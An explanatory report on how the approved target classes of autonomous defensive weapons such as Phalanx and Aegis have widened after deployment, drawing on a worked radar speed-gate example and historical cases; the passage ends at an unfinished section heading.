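# Keeping the target classes of autonomous defensive weapons fixed after deployment

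## What a target class is and how it can change

An autonomous defensive system is a weapon that protects a ship, vehicle, base or border and, once a person has switched it on, can select and engage incoming or intruding targets without a further human decision. The best known is the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which began as a defence against anti-ship missiles and is now also used against boats, mortar shells and drones. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Most autonomous defensive systems are operator-supervised, meaning that a person watches and can stop the weapon but need not approve each shot.

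The official definitions of an autonomous weapon are similar, despite the long argument over them. The Pentagon's directive and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), both describe weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, and a June 2026 draft from the talks in Geneva adds the word "identify". None of them makes clear what selecting means. Sari points out that in practice people choose a category of target in advance, and the machine finds members of it.

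A weapon's target class consists of the kinds of object or person that those responsible for the weapon intend and have approved it to engage. Anti-ship missiles are one example. Most defensive systems have classes made up of materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles, drones, boats and vehicles, rather than people.

A target class is a human idea that no sensor measures. Sensors measure speed, size, heat, shape, sound or weight, so engineers have to translate the class into a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the machine treats as a target. The weapon stores its profiles in a target library, which may be a table of values or a trained model. An update can replace this library.

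Richard Moyes wrote in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit, that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent". A landmine with a pressure plate detects only weight. Its designer intends it for enemy soldiers, but its profile is "more than 10 kg", which also includes civilians and animals.

Let C be the target class and P the set of things that would actually trigger the weapon. The weapon works as intended on things in both sets. It lets through threats that are in C but not P, and fires on harmless things that are in P but not C. Shrinking P protects harmless things but usually lets more threats through. As Article 36 notes, a crude profile can still be tolerable if the commander tightly controls where and when the weapon runs, but only if the commander knows what falls inside P, including unintended objects. With a machine-learned profile, it may be impossible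 to know this, because the things that trigger it by mistake need not look anything like a target to a human.

### A worked example: the speed gate

A hypothetical radar-guided gun on a ship fires at approaching objects faster than 150 metres per second. Its target class is anti-ship missiles and attacking jets. A sea-skimming missile at 280 m/s and a jet at 200 m/s exceed the speed threshold, but a helicopter at 60 m/s and a light aircraft at 55 m/s do not.

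Real radars have filters of this sort. The Australian defence magazine ADBR describes a "velocity gate", a programmable threshold that keeps birds and other clutter off the operator's screen. Its example is a gate open from 150 to 1,934 knots (about 77 to 995 m/s). A radar with that gate would filter out Russia's Orlan-10 drone, which has a top speed of 81 knots (roughly 42 m/s).

Suppose an enemy starts sending propeller drones at about 50 m/s, and the navy lowers its gate to 40 m/s. The profile now includes the drone, but also the helicopter and the light aircraft, which nobody wanted to add. Opening the gate only from 40 to 52 m/s and again above 150 m/s could still admit other aircraft. A helicopter can fly at any speed down to a hover, and light aircraft slow down to land. Radar measures closing speed, so an airliner crossing at an angle can show 50 m/s too.

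The second test is size. Radar cross-section measures how large an object appears to a radar. ADBR gives about six square metres for an F-4 Phantom fighter and, lacking public figures on small attack drones, uses a cruise missile's 0.05 square metres for them. A size limit on all objects would exclude the attacking jets from the profile although they belong to the class, so the navy applies the limit only to slow objects. Anything below 150 m/s must also have a cross-section under half a square metre.

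| Object (illustrative speed) | Gate at 150 m/s | Gate at 40 m/s | Gate at 40 m/s, with size limit on slow objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile (280 m/s) | fires | fires | fires |
| Jet (200 m/s) | fires | fires | fires |
| Helicopter (60 m/s) | holds | fires | holds |
| Light aircraft (55 m/s) | holds | fires | holds, if its radar return is large enough |
| Enemy propeller drone (50 m/s) | holds | fires | fires |
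| Friendly drone of the same build (50 m/s) | holds | fires | fires |

This fixes only part of the problem. Shape and material affect radar cross-section as much as size does, so a light aircraft built of composites might fall under the limit, and the friendly drone is still in the target class. If the navy lowers the speed gate again to include an Orlan-10 at an easy cruise, geese will start to pass it too. ADBR puts a flock's cross-section at 0.1 to 1 square metre, close enough to a small munition's that a filter set to exclude geese may also exclude the munition.

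Other tests also have gaps. A heading test, which checks whether an object's course leads to the ship, excludes a helicopter that is passing by but keeps one that is coming in to land on the deck. Micro-Doppler processing separates drones from birds by detecting the extra frequency shifts from spinning blades, but helicopters and light aircraft have spinning blades too. Each test narrows P by some measurable property, but none of them measures who sent an object or why.

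A test can also work as a veto. Article 36 considers a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. It finds the idea manageable, provided the veto isn't treated as a reason to leave the system on continuously or watch it less closely. That condition is hard to meet, because a better filter is likely to persuade a captain to do both.

Something similar to the speed-gate example happened in February 2023, although people made the decision to shoot. After a Chinese balloon crossed North America, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, NORAD, adjusted the velocity gates on its radars. It began to see more small, slow objects, and within days American fighters had shot down three of them, according to DefenseScoop's *NORAD adjusts radar ‘gates’ to sharpen detection of anomalous objects* (2023). John Kirby, the White House spokesman on security,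 said that one reason "we're seeing more is because we're looking for more". At the Pentagon's briefing (transcribed by Rev, 2023), Assistant Secretary Melissa Dalton acknowledged that companies and research organisations also operate objects at those altitudes. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response* (2023), the president said that the military had acted under "established parameters". On that account, NORAD had changed which objects its radars filtered out, while the rule for dealing with unknown objects stayed the same.

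### Five routes of change

Lowering a gate is only one way in which a weapon can come to engage new things.

*Hardware redesign.* Engineers fit a new sensor, gun or missile that lets the weapon detect or hit things it could not before. With a heat camera, for example, a radar-guided gun can use target profiles that no radar setting could express. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, surveyed ten newer systems and found that cheap, exchangeable sensors and payloads had widened the range of jobs a single platform could do.

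*Replacement of the target library.* Technicians load new values or a newly trained model and leave the hardware as it is. The move from 150 to 40 m/s is an example. This is probably the cheapest way to change a target class and the hardest to notice from outside, since two guns that look identical can have different classes. Article 36 does not object in principle to profiles changing between uses, so long as somebody has approved the new ones for that system and the commander understands them.

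*Learning in the field.* ADBR describes radars that could get better at recognising drones by learning from what they detect each day. In that design the radar alerts an operator, but if the same process fed a trigger, P would drift without anyone deciding that it should. Article 36 considers it "highly erosive" of the purpose of weapons reviews for a state to argue that learning doesn't change a weapon if reviewers approved its capacity to learn. The ICRC concludes that a weapon whose machine learning alters its behaviour after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful.

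*New use of an unchanged weapon.* A commander whose gun has its gate set at 40 m/s might decide to use it against enemy helicopters, since it will fire at them anyway. C has then grown while P has stayed the same. Relocation is a harder case, because it can change what the weapon will strike without anyone enlarging the class. Article 36 gives the example of a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles and uses a weapon that homes on the heat of any vehicle engine. On a road with civilian traffic, the same weapon with the same orders will hit cars.

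Loosening a rule can widen a target class without any change to the weapon itself. Suppose a ship's standing orders let its gun fire by itself only at fast objects and require a human decision for slow ones. If an admiral removes that restriction, the gun may fire by itself at slow objects too. Loosening a definition can have the same effect. Article 36 recalls the suggestion, made about casualties of US drone strikes, that men of military age could be presumed combatants.

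### Scope creep and misidentification

Scope creep is growth of the target class beyond what was first approved, by any of these routes. It includes growth that a government later examined and approved, as well as growth that nobody noticed. Misidentification is not scope creep, because the class stays the same when a weapon mistakenly engages an object outside it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened. The battery's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radar emissions. The battery's crew queried the jet electronically but got no friendly reply, most likely because the jet's transponder had lost power without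 warning its crew. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

Friendly Tornados were never in Patriot's target class. The fault lay partly in the profile's criteria, which reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry called the criteria "very broad" and thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Although the system analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article on an Australian Army website, a jet returning to land still met the criteria.

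Misidentification differs from deliberate expansion of the target class in that those responsible would call the shot an error. They held an inquiry after the Tornado was shot down, whereas a crew is congratulated when its ship's gun shoots down a drone not mentioned in the gun's original approval. Tighter profiles, working transponders and better training reduce misidentification, but they don't prevent people from deliberately expanding the target class.

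Deliberately adding to a target class can also make misidentification more likely. In the speed-gate example, adding the drone to the class creates a risk that the weapon will mistake a light aircraft for a target. A navy that approves the addition accepts some of that risk, even if no one records it.

### Why defensive systems have had lenient treatment

*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch 2023), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper have raised far fewer objections than newer weapons. Both systems operate from a static position, so the user knows roughly where force will fall. The user is also present and can switch them off if circumstances change. Finally, their target profiles are fixed and fairly simple (projectiles in the sky), so the user can understand what might trigger them.

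Lawyers also point out that an incoming missile is a military objective by its nature and will still be one a few seconds later, whereas a bridge is a military objective only in certain circumstances. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) accept that a user may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching a profile limited to missiles or warships is a lawful target. But they think that most combat also requires live supervision and limits on the surroundings in which the weapon is used, in addition to limits on its settings. The ICRC observes that current practice mostly meets these conditions, since civilians are usually absent and a person supervises almost all such weapons in real time.

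*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, disputes that the leniency was earned. It argues that decades of using these systems have gradually reduced human control and set a poor precedent for what counts as control. The Patriot case supports at least part of this. The system had a crew at the console and a target class consisting of missiles, but the relative simplicity that makes a profile easy to understand also makes it crude, and the crew had been trained to trust the system.

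A more important difficulty for this report is that two of these justifications, the simple profile and the unmistakably military target, are claims about a particular target class. Few civilian objects approach a warship at 280 m/s, but many fly at 55 m/s.

### The case for and against letting target classes grow

Attackers adapt, and a defence that cannot adapt with them stops working. Slow drones appeal to attackers partly because they fly below the speeds that many radars were set to detect. Boulanin and colleagues note that armed forces may see using an autonomous weapon as an ethical obligation, because it reduces the risk to their own people. A commander who left a ship's gun unable to target drones for procedural reasons would find that hard to justify to the crew. The law does not obviously forbid adding drones to the gun's targets either, since an armed drone on its way to a ship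 is presumably as military by nature as a missile. Updates can also narrow a profile. The tighter Patriot criteria that the British inquiry wanted would have required a change to the programmed values. A rule that fixes the target class should therefore still allow changes to the profile.

However, an approval is a judgement about a particular weapon used against particular targets. Testers fired the weapon at those targets, and lawyers considered what else might be in the sky. If a new file or a reworded order can then expand the class, the original judgement no longer covers the weapon as it is now used. Kayser expects continued steps towards more autonomy rather than a watershed moment, and each step can look reasonable next to the one before. The ICRC sees constraints already loosening on where such weapons operate and what they target. This is part of its case for binding limits on target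 types, which are a subject of the draft rules in Geneva.

Hardly anyone argues that a ship may not defend itself against drones, or that a weapon should be allowed to rewrite its own targets unseen. The two sides disagree about which changes should send a weapon back to the people who approved it. Article 36 reports that states in the Geneva talks have generally said a weapon needs a new review when a change is significant for how it operates. Lowering the gate from 150 to 40 m/s changes one number in a file, so a programme office could log it as a routine adjustment. But the change could also bring light aircraft into the target class, which would give their pilots reason to call it a new weapon.

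## Phalanx, from anti-ship missiles to boats, mortar shells and drones

On 21 October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Until then, fleets had planned their air defences around piloted aircraft. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the sinking caused a panic among the world's navies. One American response was Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun from General Dynamics with its radars and computer on the same mount. The US Navy tested a prototype at sea in 1973 and put the first production guns on the carrier Coral Sea in 1980.

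### From radar contact to kill

Phalanx has two radars. The search radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles. The computer starts a track and checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum. The computer discards any object that fails one of these tests.

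Those tests make up most of the gun's target profile. Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found that air defence systems in general identify threats by just two criteria, trajectory and velocity. Many larger systems also query an aircraft's transponder to see whether it is friendly, but Phalanx does not.

The second radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. That radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, while the computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim until they meet, a process engineers call closed-loop spotting. The computer counts a kill when the object vanishes from the radar, or breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. The gun then turns to the next threat. The computer can handle up to six threats at a time.

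A missile flying at 280 m/s, as in the speed-gate example, is 66 seconds away when the search radar detects it, 33 seconds away at lock-on and 13 seconds away when the gun fires. In automatic mode the gun goes through this sequence on its own, though people load it, switch it on, choose the mode and can override it. In manual mode the computer runs the same tests and recommends firing, but the operator fires.

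### Blocks 0 to 1A: the same targets, better covered

The Navy calls the gun's major versions blocks. Block 0, the 1980 version, was a last defence against anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft that had got past the fleet's other weapons. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a presentation for Raytheon, the gun's current maker, still gave this as the primary mission.

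After French-built Exocet missiles hit several British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, the US Navy wanted to know how well Phalanx would work against such missiles. It mounted a gun on an old destroyer, the Stoddard, in November 1983 and spent a year testing it against many kinds of targets, some with live warheads. The Navy used the lessons in Block 1, which entered service in 1988. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* lists a search radar that covers the sky from the horizon to straight overhead, a larger magazine and a rule that matches the length of a burst to the type of target. Later Block 1 guns fired 4,500 rounds a minute instead of 3,000. Block 1A added a new computer that could track missiles through sharp turns.

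These upgrades did not enlarge the target class. The Navy had always wanted to stop anti-ship missiles, and missiles that dive or swerve belong to that class. The upgrades made the target profile match the class more closely by letting the gun detect and hit missiles that Block 0 would have missed. A new version number is therefore weak evidence that the target class has grown.

### Block 1B and the surface mode

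The target class grew with Block 1B, which the Navy installed on the frigate Underwood in 1999. Engineers had added an infrared camera and longer barrels to the mount. Martin's list of "added missions" includes small, fast surface craft and slow-flying helicopters and aircraft. These missions were added because ships working close to shore faced attackers who might come in a speedboat. The U.S. Navy's public fact file, *MK 15* (2021), says the new sensor lets Phalanx counter these "asymmetric" threats.

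Raytheon's test targets included boats travelling at 50 and 80 knots (about 26 and 41 m/s), which a minimum speed suited to missiles would exclude. The camera lets the gun also find targets by their heat, so here a hardware redesign expanded the target class.

Martin's full list of targets for the system is broader than the missions. It includes supersonic missiles, jet skis, helicopters, 155 mm shells, mine simulators and a swimmer, who is the only person on the list. One label among the accompanying pictures reads "Track Only Op", so the gun may not have fired at everything listed.

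The Navy's fact file gives the date and the ship but doesn't identify who approved the enlargement. Someone accepted the camera and paid for it, but the public accounts don show whether anyone separately considered if a gun accepted for shooting down missiles should also engage boats and helicopters.

Outside observers were slow to notice the change. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) accepted lighter regulation for defensive weapons, which US policy exempts from senior review if they do not select humans as targets. The paper gave Phalanx as an example of a system "designed to sense an incoming munition", although by then the gun had also been able to engage boats and helicopters for more than a decade.

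### The land version

The approval of the land version is much better documented. In June 2004 the American-led command in Iraq, whose bases were under mortar fire, sent an urgent request for a system that could destroy mortar rounds in the air. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives* (Bloodsworth, 2009) records that the Army Strategic Planning Board validated the request on 10 September. A demonstration followed in November at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In January 2005 the results went to the Army's vice chief of staff, the Secretary of the Navy and the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The first gun reached a base in Iraq that May, according to the Pentagon's 2006 test report, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*.

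The land-based Phalanx made its first combat interception in March 2006, which was also the first by any Phalanx (Bloodsworth, 2010, *C-RAM*). The gun had by then been deployed at sea for 26 years to defend against missiles. Nobody had planned its role on land when it entered service.

According to Martin, the land-based mount shared 99.9% of its hardware with the ship version. The Army placed it on a trailer with a generator and a chiller, and StrategyPage (2010) describes new software that let it take data from other radars and shoot down artillery shells. The system predicts where a shell will land, instead of testing whether an object could hit the ship, and engages shells that threaten the defended area.

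The ammunition had to change as well. The naval gun fires solid metal bullets, which could fall on people if they missed their target over a base instead of the sea. Raytheon conceded in a 2006 brochure that in a populated area outgoing rounds might be more dangerous than incoming ones. The land gun therefore fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they hit nothing. The brochure says the residue causes "virtually no damage" but does not name the studies behind this claim.

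Bloodsworth reports that later modifications also needed a safety confirmation from the Army's test centre and a report from its evaluators on capabilities and limitations before the Army fielded them. This is about as close as the Phalanx record comes to a working procedure for target changes, and the Army carried it out at wartime speed. But the procedure had gaps. In 2006 the Pentagon's testers found that crews were using ad hoc tactics developed during demonstrations and in Iraq. Senior officials had seen what the gun could do against its new targets before the Army had settled how to use it.

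The class is also narrower on land in one respect. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the land gun engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship gun can also engage surface craft. They attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. The maker had a wider class in mind. Raytheon's brochure mentions speeding cars loaded with explosives, and Martin's slide on the threats to a protected site includes lightly armoured vehicles and "slow civilian aircraft". Because the two guns share so much hardware, a decision about how to use the land gun probably did more to exclude these targets than any technical limit.

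The land version has stayed in service. A Raytheon spokesman told Navy Times that the system had defeated 105 attacks by 2008. Defense Daily reported that the system shot down one of five rockets aimed at Kabul airport in August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three of the others landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without causing harm.

### Drones and the Red Sea

Drones became a Phalanx target without a new block of the weapon. Martin's 2007 presentation included them among the threats to a protected site, but the gun's "added missions" covered only boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. By 2021 the Navy's fact file listed unmanned aircraft among the targets Block 1B can counter. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* credits the infrared camera with better performance against them.

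New software may also have helped. DSIAC's *Up Close and Personal* (2018) describes an upgrade to the radar's signal processing across the whole US fleet, due for completion in 2019, but Raytheon's director of close-in defence could not go into detail about it. Or little may have changed except the description of its targets, since a propeller drone is a small, slow aircraft to the gun's sensors, and slow aircraft were already in the target class.

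The current target list in General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *20mm M61A1 Gatling Gun* also includes surface mines and "small terrorist aircraft". A target profile for the latter can only specify small aircraft on a threatening course, so a person has to judge whether terrorists are flying them.

On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile, the kind of target Phalanx was originally meant to stop, and the destroyer Gravely shot it down in the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the region, did not name the weapon used. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reported that a senior defence official had confirmed it was Phalanx. A missile flying at 280 m/s covers a nautical mile in under seven seconds. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reported that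 this was the first time in the campaign that a US warship had needed the gun, and that destroyers had earlier stopped such missiles at eight miles or more.

The Houthis had also sent dozens of attack drones, but the Gravely interception is not evidence of how well Phalanx performs against them. It does show why navies keep an automatic mode, because the ship needed the gun that night even though longer-range missiles are supposed to make it unnecessary.

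The Navy has kept finding new uses for the mount. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, lists the land gun, a launcher called SeaRAM that replaces the gun with guided missiles, and a laser platform. Those adaptations change what the mount fires. Newer turrets designed from the start to shoot drones now compete with it for some of its work.

### What the operator does in each mode

Against missiles, the crew makes its main decisions early, when it chooses automatic mode and sets the limits. After that it watches. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns, as the last line of defence, normally run this way, with a person able to abort. Someone who first looks at the screen when the gun locks on has about twenty seconds before it fires.

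Boats allow more time, since a 50-knot boat takes nearly two and a half minutes to cover two nautical miles. The Navy's fact file describes the fully automatic sequence only for missiles and fast aircraft, and Martin says the infrared camera is for "visual target ID". The camera's tracker can follow a boat by itself, but the arrangement makes most sense if a person looks at the picture and decides whether the boat is hostile, because a fishing boat and an attacker's speedboat can have the same speed, course and heat.

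On land, the gun is part of a network in which other radars detect a shell and a command post sends the gun the tracks of nearby aircraft and a message labelled "Fire Permit" in Bloodsworth's 2009 diagram. The diagram doesn't show whether a person grants the permit for each shell or for a longer period. Lawrence (2009), in *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets*, describes a private on night shift in Basra who, within seconds of an alert, acquired the incoming rockets, tracked them and sounded the alarm for the whole base. A mortar shell falling on a base under fire is clearly hostile, so the harder judgement is whether a friendly helicopter is behind it.

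### What the built-in limits restrict

Phalanx has many safeguards, and most have nothing to do with the class of target.

| Limit | What it restricts | Effect on the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Firing cut-outs (mechanical stops and software) | Direction: the gun cannot fire into its own ship | None |
| Programmable no-engage sectors | Direction, and timing if the crew changes them | None |
| Engagement zones drawn around known flight paths | Place and time | None, though they protect some aircraft |
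| Standby and manual modes | Timing, and who fires | None by themselves |
| Tests of course | Behaviour: the object must be approaching and able to hit | Narrow the profile |
| Minimum and maximum speed | Kind of object, roughly | Narrow the profile, but the operator can adjust them |

The speed limits come closest to fixing what the gun will shoot at. The operator can change them by hand, with good reason, since a crew may meet an attacker slower than anyone foresaw. But this makes them among the easiest settings to change, while the ship's own superstructure is protected by steel stops.

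Limits on the direction of fire work even when the gun's computer misidentifies a target. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri released a cloud of chaff, radar-reflecting strips meant to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic target acquisition mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, about three miles away, and injured nobody. A no-engage sector that kept covering the battleship as the ships moved would have prevented the burst, however the computer classified the chaff.

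Limiting when a defensive weapon may fire can leave a ship unprotected, a risk that crews know well. When an Iraqi jet hit the frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, the ship's Phalanx was in standby and did not engage.

### The A-6 shot down in 1996

On 4 June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack jet, west of Hawaii during the multinational exercise RIMPAC. The jet was towing a radar-reflecting target for the Yugiri to practise on, but the gun's radar locked onto the jet instead. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the jet's height as 700 feet and its speed as 340 knots. American officials said the target was about two and a half miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said the tow cable was only 100 metres long. Both airmen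 ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up.

Although a mechanical fault was suspected at first, the Japanese investigation blamed human error, as The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported. The gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain did not notice the mistake. According to NavWeaps, the gun was under manual control.

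The jet was misidentified, as in the Tornado case, and nobody had widened the gun's profile beforehand. It was flying at about 175 m/s, fast enough to pass even the strict 150 m/s gate in the worked example, and the gun's targets had included fast, low aircraft since 1980. An enemy Intruder on the same course would have been a proper target, and the gun's tests could not distinguish the two. Only the crew could, and they misidentified the jet in clear weather during a planned exercise, with a person giving the order.

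Three years later, Block 1B added slow aircraft and helicopters to the gun's targets, and every harmless one depends on the kind of human check that failed on the Yugiri. The same upgrade added cameras, and The War Zone points out that these help crews to recognise friendly aircraft by sight. They are valuable when the operator has time to look before the gun fires.

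## The Standard Missile and its launcher, from aircraft to satellites, ships and land targets

American destroyers in the Red Sea seldom needed Phalanx, because longer-range missiles usually destroyed the attacker first. Aegis, the combat system that directs those missiles, links a ship's radar, computers, displays and launchers. The Navy developed it in the 1970s to defend ships against aircraft, anti-ship cruise missiles, surface craft and submarines, and first deployed it in 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2018). Aegis's target class was therefore much wider than Phalanx's from the start. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

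An Aegis ship's main air-defence weapon is the Standard Missile, a family of missiles that share parts but have different targets. The SM-2 is used against aircraft and cruise missiles. The SM-3 destroys ballistic missiles above the atmosphere by colliding with them. The SM-6 is a longer-range air-defence missile. CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)*, an entry in the Washington think tank's missile database, describes it as a combination of the SM-3's rocket motors, the SM-2's airframe and a radar seeker from an air-to-air missile.

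Ships fire all of them from the Mk 41, a block of vertical cells set into the deck. Lockheed Martin (2008), which makes the launcher, advertised it as suited to "every threat in naval warfare" and had by then delivered or taken orders for more than 11,000 cells. A cell can also hold a Tomahawk, a cruise missile used mainly against targets on land. The launcher is therefore not tied to any target class, which later caused considerable trouble.

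### What Aegis can do without a human order

Aegis's central computer is called Command and Decision. In Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, Navy captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer Ramage, explains the computer's four settings.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the objects the radar is tracking | Carry out the engagement and fire |
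| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide and fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets its parameters | Nothing, though a person can intervene |

Only Auto-Special makes Aegis an autonomous defensive system in the strict sense. A captain can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give little warning, and Auto SM for aircraft.

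Crews set this up in "doctrine statements", in effect small programs that tell Command and Decision how to treat each kind of object. A board of the ship's officers and senior sailors starts drafting them months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. The crew therefore writes its own target profiles, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 chose among a handful of modes whose rules engineers had written years before.

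So the set of things an Aegis ship will fire at automatically can change with every deployment, and the Navy regards this as a strength. As a safeguard, only the captain can activate doctrine, and the captain can delegate that power to the officer on watch only in written orders. When the ship arrives in a new region, the crew also disables the weapons and runs the doctrine against local traffic to see whether anything there would cause the ship to fire. A similar test over Kuwait in 2003 might have shown that jets coming home to land met Patriot's criteria for a missile.

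The crew disables the weapons with a key-operated switch, and no voltage can reach a launcher unless the key is in and turned. Scharre watched Galluch's sailors demonstrate the four settings in a simulator. The manual shot took less than a minute, Semi-Auto cut that by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight. These precautions control whether the ship fires, and someone adding a new kind of target would not have to defeat any of them.

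Galluch said he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no doctrine active at all. Part of the reason for such caution is the cruiser Vincennes, an Aegis ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter that had taken off from the same airport, and the captain gave the order to fire. People made this misidentification, and Scharre argues that under well-written doctrine the system would have held fire, because the airliner was on a commercial route with its transponder on. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, also blames overloaded operators, and in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) he says better automation might have prevented the shootdown. Perhaps it would have,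 but only if the crew had foreseen an airliner climbing towards a gun battle when it wrote the doctrine.

Automatic fire is for air and missile defence, where there are only seconds to react. The Standard Missile's newer targets (a satellite, ships and sites on land) were added separately from this automatic use. People chose the satellite weeks in advance, and somebody normally picks the target before an SM-6 is fired at a ship, although the missile steers itself at the end of its flight. Work explains that the Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person selects its target before activating it. Most of what follows is therefore about a defensive missile's target class growing under human control, which matters for autonomous systems because Auto-Special uses the same missiles, computers and launchers.

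### Thirty days to add a satellite

USA-193 was an American reconnaissance satellite that stopped responding soon after it reached orbit. By early 2008 it was about to fall back to Earth with more than 1,000 pounds of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, in a tank that the government expected to survive re-entry. President George W. Bush ordered the military to destroy the satellite. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*, the military chose the SM-3 largely because the system had hit ballistic missiles in 13 of 15 attempts.

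The SM-3 was built to intercept ballistic missiles, so a satellite was outside its target class. *Satellite Shootdown*, Antonelli's account on a Navy website, lists the problems this caused. The satellite flew higher and faster than any target the system had intercepted, so the radar and the missile's seeker had to pick it up from farther away, and the missile had to fly longer and steer more accurately. The SM-3 finds its target by heat, and after more than a year in space the satellite was much colder than a ballistic missile. Aegis also had default settings that prevented it from engaging friendly objects, and the satellite belonged to the United States. Antonelli does not explain how the engineers dealt with these defaults.

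Lockheed Martin's engineers rewrote hundreds of lines of code and tested them on a land-based copy of the ship's system in New Jersey. The Navy then installed the modified programs on three ships, the cruiser Lake Erie and the destroyers Decatur and Russell. Raytheon modified three missiles. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported before the launch that Lake Erie carried two of them and Decatur one. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates approved the shot at about 1 p.m. Washington time on 20 February. Lake Erie fired a single missile at 10:26 that night and hit the satellite at an altitude of 247 kilometres. The missile and satellite met at a combined speed of about 22,000 miles an hour, or nearly 10 kilometres a second.

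At a news briefing the next day, General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited the people who had got the work done in 30 days and called the change "a one-time mod" (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing with Gen. Cartwright from the Pentagon*, 2008). He expected removing the software and test wiring to take a couple of weeks. Antonelli confirms that the ships went back to their normal configurations over the following weeks and that the unfired missiles returned to the factory for "de-modification".

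This is a rare case of a target class growing and then shrinking again. Cartwright explained that with the modification installed, neither the ship nor the missile could do anything else. A modified cruiser would have been useless against ballistic missiles, so the Navy had a strong incentive to undo the change. If the new software had added the new role while keeping the old one, the Navy seems much less likely to have sent the missiles back.

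The reversal also removed less than it seems to, because the engineers kept their code, their models of the target and their experience of doing the job once. A rear admiral whom Antonelli quotes attributed the success to the system's "performance margin", the difference between what a weapon has to do and what it can do. A weapon with a lot of margin has a potential target class much larger than its approved one. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, concludes in its fact sheet *US Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* that a rival cannot verify whether the United States has modified more SM-3s to hit satellites.

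Some observers also doubted the official reason for the shot. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, pointed out that scores of large objects fall from orbit every year without casualties or any military response. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile thirteen months earlier, so a demonstration that the United States could do the same would have been timely. Cartwright insisted that only the hydrazine justified the shot, but it demonstrated that ability whatever the motive.

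The SM-3's target class has since also grown within missile defence, its ordinary role. Aegis missile defence was originally meant for short-, medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2019) recorded that a larger version of the interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, had led the Pentagon to study a wider role. In November 2020, a Block IIA destroyed a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile.

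### The SM-6 and ships

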